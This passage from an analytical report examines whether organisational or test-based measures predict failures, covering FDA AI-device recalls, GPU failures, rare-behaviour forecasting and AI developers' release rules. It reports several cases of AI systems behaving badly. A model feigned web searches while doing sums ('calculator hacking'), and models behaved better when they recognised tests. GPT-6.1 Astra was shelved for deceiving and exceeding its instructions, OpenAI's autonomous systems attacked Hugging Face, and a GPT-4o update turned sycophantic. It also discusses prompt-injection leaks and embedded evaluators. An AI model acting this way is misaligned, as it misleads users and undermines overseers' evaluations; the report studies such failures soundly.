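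The NRC gave safety culture a larger role in its system in 2006. Inspectors began to label each finding with the organisational weakness behind it, if there was one. If a plant had four or more findings with the same label within a year, and the NRC doubted that the plant was dealing with the problem, it could declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue". The NRC later raised the number of findings required.

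If cross-cutting issues usually appeared before a plant's performance declined, they would be strong evidence that organisational measures can give early warning. But simply comparing dates would exaggerate their value, because the issues are made up of inspection findings, and a serious finding can also lower a plant's rating. A lower rating then brings extra inspections, which produce more findings and so more issues. A fair test would start with plants that had only green findings, divide them into those with and without a cross-cutting issue, and compare how many in each group received a more serious finding in the following year.

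Even that test would include few cases, because the United States has about 100 reactors and only a few at a time have been in the NRC's worst performance categories.

### Inspections assigned at random

To find out whether changing an organisation prevents accidents, researchers need to compare organisations that differ only in whether someone intervened. Ordinary inspection records don't provide this comparison because inspectors often visit after a complaint or an accident. Inspected companies may therefore be more dangerous than most, or may have improved anyway after an unusually bad year.

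California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected from lists of companies in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspections lowered the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% in the years that followed. There was no sign that they reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business.

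This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between climate and injuries, because the workplaces inspected were chosen at random. It shows that outside pressure can make an organisation safer, but not whether the improvement came from systemic or proximate changes. After a fine for an unguarded saw, managers might fix only that saw or check every machine, and the study could not distinguish between these responses.

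It also does not show which measure forecasts injuries best, since any workplace on the list could be selected whatever its condition. The same three researchers came closer to answering that question in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), which examined a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the government had chosen workplaces differently.

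Sending inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries would have more than doubled the number prevented, and sending them where the most injuries were expected would have done nearly as well. A good forecast was therefore also a good guide to prevention in this programme, though that may not be true elsewhere. The forecasts used records such as a workplace's past injuries and inspections. Testing whether climate surveys would have improved them would have required surveying the same workplaces before the inspectors arrived.

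## Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Researchers can therefore compare recalled devices with devices that were not recalled, which incident databases do not allow. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts more than 1,600 authorised devices, with radiology the largest group.

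### Clearance and recall

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the maker has to show that a device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The maker usually does not have to test the device on patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next, because the older device may never have been tested on patients either.

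FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as a company's correction or removal of a device that violates FDA law. The device may stay on the market while the company repairs it, adjusts its settings or changes its label, and the company nearly always acts voluntarily. In a Class I recall there is a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, while in a Class III recall harm is unlikely. A recall appears in the database only if a device has a fault, someone notices it and the company reports what it did, so a study of recalls measures all three together.

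### Public and private companies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the 950 devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events.

The 92% partly reflects a few products that were recalled repeatedly. In an overlapping sample of 691 devices, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 of a single device. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis, a logistic regression whose outcome was whether a device had ever been recalled. After they adjusted for clinical validation, medical specialty and whether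 the device was cleared before 2020, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices as for other devices (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6).

The paper does not give the raw risks, but an odds ratio of 5.9 would be consistent with public companies having made about 52 of the 60 recalled devices. The risk of recall would then be about 10% for a public company's device and 2% for a private company's. A regulator who flagged every public company's device would catch most later recalls, but would have to flag half the market, and nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

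Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly. They did not measure this pressure, and private companies may face it too. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that investors in AI health start-ups care far more about FDA clearance than about evidence that patients benefit.

Sales could explain some of the difference. Public companies accounted for 98.7% of all recalled units, which suggests that their products are much more widely used, and the regression did not adjust for this. Suppose each hospital that uses a flawed device has a 1% chance of noticing the flaw in a given year. The chance that at least one hospital notices it that year is about 5% if five hospitals use the device and about 87% if 200 do.

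Public companies may also be quicker to report the faults they find. FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* shows how much reporting can affect the number of recalls. Annual recalls of all medical devices rose from 604 in 2003 to 1,190 in 2012, an increase of 97%. The increase was only 27% when radiology companies and companies that inspectors had cited for failing to report or document corrections properly were excluded. The FDA believes that the cited companies started reporting more of their recalls, and some companies told the agency that they had become more vigilant. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the result for public companies surprised the team because they had expected these companies to manage risk better. But better risk management could itself produce more recalls.

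Vigilance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Of the companies that inspectors cited over reporting, 97% were also cited for problems with their quality systems, so companies with many recalls may have more faults as well as better reporting. Counting only Class I recalls would help separate the two, because companies are less able to overlook a fault that could kill someone. But only about 5% of device recalls in 2012 were Class I, and the same share of Lee and colleagues' 182 events would be nine, too few for a regression.

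### Missing studies and missing information

Lee and colleagues also sorted the devices by clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on their past data. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The validation information came from the FDA's public summaries, which Lin and colleagues caution may leave out evidence that the company submitted.

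Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, separated devices that had no clinical study from those whose records did not show whether there had been one. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
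| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Missing information was thus almost as bad a sign as having no study. A hospital choosing between two devices could treat the gap as a warning without knowing the reason for it. But the reason matters for prevention, because publishing an existing study would not make a device safer.

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other factors. They used a Bayesian survival model, which estimates how quickly recalls occur. Their version also pulls weakly supported effects towards zero, a sensible precaution with more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalled devices. Missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time devices with missing information were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with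 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing. Ren and colleagues call missing information one of the most significant factors, but they used a lenient standard, accepting any association with at least an 80% probability, under the model, of being in the stated direction.

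The adjusted figure may also be too low for someone deciding at launch, because the model adjusts for problems that people reported after launch. If untested devices fail more often and those failures lead to reports, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of not testing from the estimate. A model limited to facts known at launch would have been more useful for a deployment decision.

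The number of devices that count as tested also depends heavily on the definition of "tested." More than half of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample had a clinical performance study. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered clinical trials and could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to one. They add that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean oversight was poor.

### What went wrong with the devices

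The strongest predictor of recall in Ren and colleagues' model was whether a device combined software with hardware. Of the 239 devices that did, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of the 664 that were software alone. The adjusted hazard ratio was 4.45 (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66).

This could also explain public companies' higher recall rate, since large public companies such as Siemens Healthineers and GE HealthCare make scanners, while start-ups are more likely to sell only software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and Ren and colleagues left out company type. In the extreme case, if public companies made all 239 combined devices and ownership did not affect the recall risk of either type, about 7% of public companies' devices would have had a recall, compared with 2% of private companies'. That is an odds ratio of about 3.5. Hardware alone could not produce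 a ratio of 5.9, but 3.5 is well within Lee and colleagues' interval.

Many of the faults had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list includes a weak battery, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Software accounted for 75% of the recalls, but often the software had flipped an image, lost a scan or opened the wrong patient's file. A perfect test of the AI model would have missed most of these faults. A measure of how carefully the company works might have caught more of them, because carelessness can affect both batteries and software. But such recalls are weak evidence about what makes AI models fail.

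The grease problem appears twice on the list, for two devices that presumably came from the same company. When one fault leads to recalls of several devices, counting each device as separate evidence in a regression makes the result look more certain than it is. Lee and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

Ren and colleagues stress problems with use, such as staff using a device in a way its maker did not intend. Reports described such problems for 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled. The hazard ratio was 3.33, but the interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Nobody could have used these reports to predict recalls when a device launched. Some were hardly early warnings, because they came from European safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action much as they do in an American recall. The model also does not seem to be limited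 to reports made before the recall.

Manufacturers rarely attribute recalls of AI devices to user error. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes recorded for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42% and use error for 1%, while 23% were still under investigation. None of the categories covers a rushed launch. The recorded causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own analyses, which may differ from hospitals' reports. If a nurse misreads a confusing screen, the hospital may report a problem with use while the manufacturer records a flaw in software design.

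### Forecasting recalls from a device's history

In *PROACTIVE-AI*, Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) describe a model that combines many small decision trees to calculate a device's risk of recall. It uses facts such as the company's name, the clearance date, the number of patients in clinical trials and the number of older devices the maker cited for comparison. They had data on 1,302 devices, 59 of which had been recalled, and set aside a random 20% for testing.

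The model flagged 13 of the 261 test devices, including 10 of the 12 that had a recall. Its AUC was 0.961 and its accuracy was 98.1%. The accuracy is less informative than the counts of flagged devices, because calling every device safe would have scored about 95%.

But Grasel and colleagues did not test the model on later devices. As in the software studies, a random split lets the model score well by recognising companies it has already seen, which would not help with a company's first product.

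The way the data were assembled is a more serious problem. The recalled devices came from Lee and colleagues' data and the others from FDA records. The two sources had different columns, so a language model filled the gaps, mostly for recalled devices. Any difference in how the sources recorded a fact could therefore reveal which devices had a recall. The clearance date could too. Lee and colleagues' search for recalls ended in November 2024, but the combined data include devices cleared in 2025, which all appear as safe if nobody added later recalls. The recall-prediction model could score well by learning that the newest devices never have recalls, and a hospital considering a new device would get false reassurance.

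The number of trial patients influenced the model's forecasts most, which Grasel and colleagues see as support for Lee and colleagues' findings. However, both studies used the same recall records, so Grasel's study is not independent confirmation of Lee's.

### Comparing the predictors

The main estimates from the two studies that report them fall into three groups:

| Kind of predictor | Predictor | Ratio (95% interval) | Known at launch |
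|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Public company (Lee and colleagues) | 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) | Yes |
| Procedural | No reported validation (Lee and colleagues) | 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Yes |
| Procedural | Study information missing (Ren and colleagues) | 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) | Yes |
| Component | Hardware combined with software (Ren and colleagues) | 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) | Yes |
| Component | Reported problem with use (Ren and colleagues) | 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71) | No |

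Company type has the largest ratio, but it is not necessarily the best predictor, because the intervals overlap, odds ratios and hazard ratios are not quite the same, and each study left out the other's strongest predictor. Public ownership is also a crude substitute for a measure of how a company is organised, since two public companies can be run very differently.

Factory inspections come closer to measuring how a company works. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspection results with later recalls of medical devices in general. The sample covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). Poor results reliably predicted recalls when the inspector was visiting a plant for the first time, but not when the same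 inspector returned. An organisational measure can therefore lose its value when the assessor becomes too familiar with the organisation. Some of the predictive power may also come from inspectors who prompt a recall themselves by finding an unreported fault.

The recall studies modestly support the view that facts about a company and its testing can help identify risky devices. They do not show that such facts predict failures better than component tests do, because none of the three studies of AI devices used a test score as a predictor. Whether a company validated its device is a fact about its procedures, while the device's error rate in that validation would be a component test result. Lin and colleagues found a figure for sensitivity in only 24% of the FDA's summaries, so outsiders could not have made the comparison for most devices.

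## How well tests of a model predict failures in use

Researchers who studied medical recalls had no test scores to compare with later failures. In other fields, people have measured components and then counted the failures that followed. Their forecasts work best for computer hardware, where parts fail often and largely at random.

### Chips in training clusters

Companies train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. All the GPUs on a job have to work together, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records from two clusters at Meta, covering 4 million jobs. Each node (a server with eight GPUs) has some chance of failing on any day. If nodes fail independently and at a constant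 rate, the mean time to failure (MTTF) of a job is:

MTTF = 1 / (N × r)

The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 nodes per day. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs, which uses 2,048 nodes, should have 2,048 × 0.0065 = 13.3 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours.

The formula closely matched the failures observed in jobs of 4 to 512 nodes, and the 1.8-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond that range. The match confirms that the time to failure shrinks in proportion to a job's size. It is weaker evidence that the formula will predict future failures, because Kokolis and colleagues calculated the failure rate, r, from jobs in the same period as those they tested it on.

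Over a year, r varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. The same large job would fail every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest. A bug in the GPUs' driver software caused one rise, and bad network links on a handful of nodes caused another. The recorded rate could also rise when engineers added a check that detected faults they had been missing. The second cluster had the same design but only 2.34 failures per 1,000 node-days, possibly because its users ran less demanding work. Predicting the second cluster's failures from the first cluster's rate would have given almost three times the actual number.

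### Forecasting rare answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely 999 times and dangerously once, and a test can easily miss the dangerous answer. Suppose the furniture retailer's security team had tried 1,000 hostile web pages on the agent, once each, and seen no leak. If the true rate were 3 leaks per 1,000 pages, the team would still see no leaks about 5% of the time, so it could not confidently rule out 300 leaks in 100,000 such encounters.

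Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, to estimate how high p will be for the worst query in a much larger set. They convert each p to a score:

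ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous queries, the theory predicts a straight line between this score and the logarithm of how rare such queries are:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

Suppose the retailer's team tries each of its 1,000 pages many times. The tenth most effective page works once in 1,000 attempts (10⁻³) and the most effective works once in 100 (10⁻²). Moving from the top 1% of pages to the top 0.1% therefore cuts the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. If the line is straight, every further tenfold increase in the number of pages cuts the exponent by a third of its current value. The best of 10,000 pages would have an exponent of about 1.33 and work 5% of the time, and the best of 100,000 would work 13% of the time.

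To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

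Some of the other forecasts were very poor. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% above, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, and developers would usually rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it.

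The "deployment" in this experiment was a larger sample of the same kind of request. The experiment therefore shows that a small test can forecast the results of a larger one, but not whether it can forecast what real users will do, especially attackers who change their approach when it fails.

Newer methods look for rare answers more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered model gives harmful answers one time in ten, and the real model is 10,000 times less likely to do so, the real rate is about 1 in 100,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Both methods estimate risk for a chosen set of prompts, so they too depend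 on how closely those prompts resemble real use.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

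The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, did so in 7. This is good evidence that a test predicts misbehaviour better when its prompts resemble those that users write.

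The assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one is harder to beat. The previous record was also hard to improve on in predicting fires at chemical plants. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would be more accurate than this assumption, but for GPT-5.4 they found no evidence that it was (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

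The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. They concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulator and the real product, and that changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

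The GPT-5.4 study was nearly prospective. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes used to judge them, but they had updated the method after the model's release. They also used the same grading model before and after the release, so both counts would miss any misbehaviour it cannot detect.

Tests can also mislead because a model that recognises one may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI found that a model could identify almost all traditional tests as tests, while it mistook only about one in twenty real conversations for tests. It labelled about the same share of simulated conversations, which replay real ones, as tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the obvious clues, but this comparison does not show how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

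Outsiders cannot run the same test because the conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, they correctly predicted in 64% of comparisons which of two models would misbehave more often. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

Agents are harder to simulate because a replayed agent could actually send an email or delete a file. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original session and a copy of the code, a judging model could not distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. This makes forecasts for agents more plausible, but it does not show that they would accurately predict how often a new agent will do harm.

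### Giving the right answer every time

Benchmark accuracy usually measures how often a model answers correctly on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could answer correctly every time. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers used six answers to each question to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

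The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Four models show how the two figures are related:

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | Expected if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
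| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the first raised to the 16th power, which assumes that failures are independent, as the formula for GPUs does. The models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions, some of which they got wrong every time. A company that used this calculation would overestimate how many groups of questions produce errors, and might wrongly assume that asking again would fix most of them.

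Passing one question is weak evidence that a model will pass a slightly different one. For each of the 12 best models, in most of the groups of four questions where the model made any error, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. A tester who tried just one version could easily have missed the fault. Some faults were also shared between models. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A company that used a second model to check the first could therefore suffer a common-cause failure, even if the two came from different developers.

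These percentages do not forecast how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and the models worked without tools. But the results show that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 when every answer had to be right.

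### A sepsis model at other hospitals

In hospitals, researchers can check a developer's figures against what happens to patients. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, about halfway between Epic's figures and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

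Epic and the outside researchers had partly measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an author of one outside study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may have just reflected that suspicion.

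Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had tuned it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, so this time the model performed about as well as Epic had reported, or better. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

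The new model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. It also needs a blood count to score patients reliably in the first hour. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patient met the criteria within that hour and no blood count was available.

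Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the result depends on the way hospitals use a model. They tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for the others. But doctors see scores as they arrive and don't know which will be the highest. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

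Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after one goes off, so that staff are not overwhelmed. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their analysis, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A false alarm in the morning could mute a correct warning in the afternoon. The model was the same in all three calculations, so the last drop came entirely from the muting rule. The new version may do better in hospitals that tune it. Wong and colleagues also judged every score separately, using a 12-hour window and no muting, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85.

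### Disengagements and crashes

Companies that test driverless cars in California report disengagements, in which the software hands control to the test driver or the driver takes over. A fall in disengagements per mile may be a poor guide to crashes, even though it looks like progress. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, reports that cars from the company Cruise were involved in 21 of the 27 driverless-car crashes reported in the state during the period the disengagement reports cover. In September and October 2017, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements.

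Cruise replied that it tested almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is unusually complex. That is a reasonable explanation for its many crashes, and it shows why a count from one city cannot be used to forecast crashes in another. A test driver can also prevent a crash by taking over, so a company with cautious drivers may have more disengagements and fewer crashes than one with bold drivers, even if their software is identical. Many crashes start with someone else's mistake, as when other vehicles hit Uber's test cars. And once a company removes the driver, there are no more driver takeovers to count.

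Two months of data from one company is not enough to show whether disengagements are useful in other circumstances. They may well help engineers compare two versions of the same software on the same streets with the same drivers, but they are much less suitable for a regulator who wants to rank companies.

Simulation avoids some of these problems because engineers can put every version of the software through the same dangerous situations. Uber's and Volvo's simulations after the Tempe crash did this, but they recreated a past crash. To test whether simulation can forecast crashes, a company would have to publish a simulated crash rate before each release and then count real crashes, much as Williams and colleagues did for chatbots. No driverless-car company appears to have published such a comparison.

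### Where the comparison is missing

Component tests predict failures well when the failures are common enough to count before and after release and the test closely resembles real use. Hardware faults and everyday chatbot misbehaviour come closest to meeting these conditions. There is much less evidence that most benchmarks predict failures. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relationship between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped", even for tests of common sense, which researchers have used for years.

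*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites several studies in which the best models on a benchmark did worse than expected in deployment, even on the same task. The researchers gave some benchmark questions more weight than others so that the scores agreed better with a separate ranking of the models by helpfulness or honesty. They could also use the new weights to rank models that had played no part in setting them. The separate ranking came from reward models, which are programs that score answers, so the weights were set to predict another test result, not failures in use.

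Tests predict severe failures least well. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Methods like that of Jones and colleagues could in principle estimate such a rate, but their study made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as it tested. Tests also cannot forecast a failure that nobody thought to measure, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

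Nobody seems to have checked whether red-team results predict which AI agents will later cause incidents. Red-team tests are still worth doing. At the retailer, two weeks of tests with hostile pages would probably have found the flaw, since one engineer had noticed it without them. But if one company's red team finds ten such flaws and another's finds two, there is no evidence yet on whether the first company is more likely to have a leak or just has a better red team.

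## What deployment decisions weigh

Companies don't know how well their tests predict incidents when they decide whether to release a model. The largest AI developers have published rules that base these decisions mostly on tests of the model. In 2026 outsiders began to collect information from inside the companies, but no company appears to have made releases formally depend on how well the company itself is organised.

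### Release rules at three companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Staff test whether a model has reached a level called High, at which it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, or Critical, at which it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

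Under its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind tests whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If the model reaches one, then before release staff review a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes Risk Reports, which set out its evidence that the risk from its current models is low.

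These three frameworks also specify who reviews the evidence and who decides, but the same procedures apply whether the company tested a model thoroughly or in a hurry. None appears to contain a rule that would, for example, delay a launch while safety objections remain unanswered.

Outside tests mostly add information about the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplemented the tests under its own framework with outside tests of abilities such as deceiving overseers, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks.

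In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model behaved in tests (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The decision was probably expensive, since people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

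This time, unlike with the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had a bad test result and acted on it. Nobody can check whether the result correctly predicted failures in use, because the model never reached users.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use, as on the model itself. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the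 final version could not have caught the problem because it arose well before that version.

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to bring evaluators in. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

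The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's arrangement at Anthropic, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The fullest accounts of OpenAI's arrangements are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

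| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

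Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But under the rule on internal-only models, Transluce could not publish anything about a shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public would mainly see results for models that had already passed OpenAI's tests.

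OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the pilot for falling short of this in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

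These limits matter more for organisational measures than for component tests. Apollo can use its access to run its own experiments on a model. But evidence that managers had ignored engineers' objections would most likely be in messages and conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that it may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. Readers would then know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

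### What the evaluators have found

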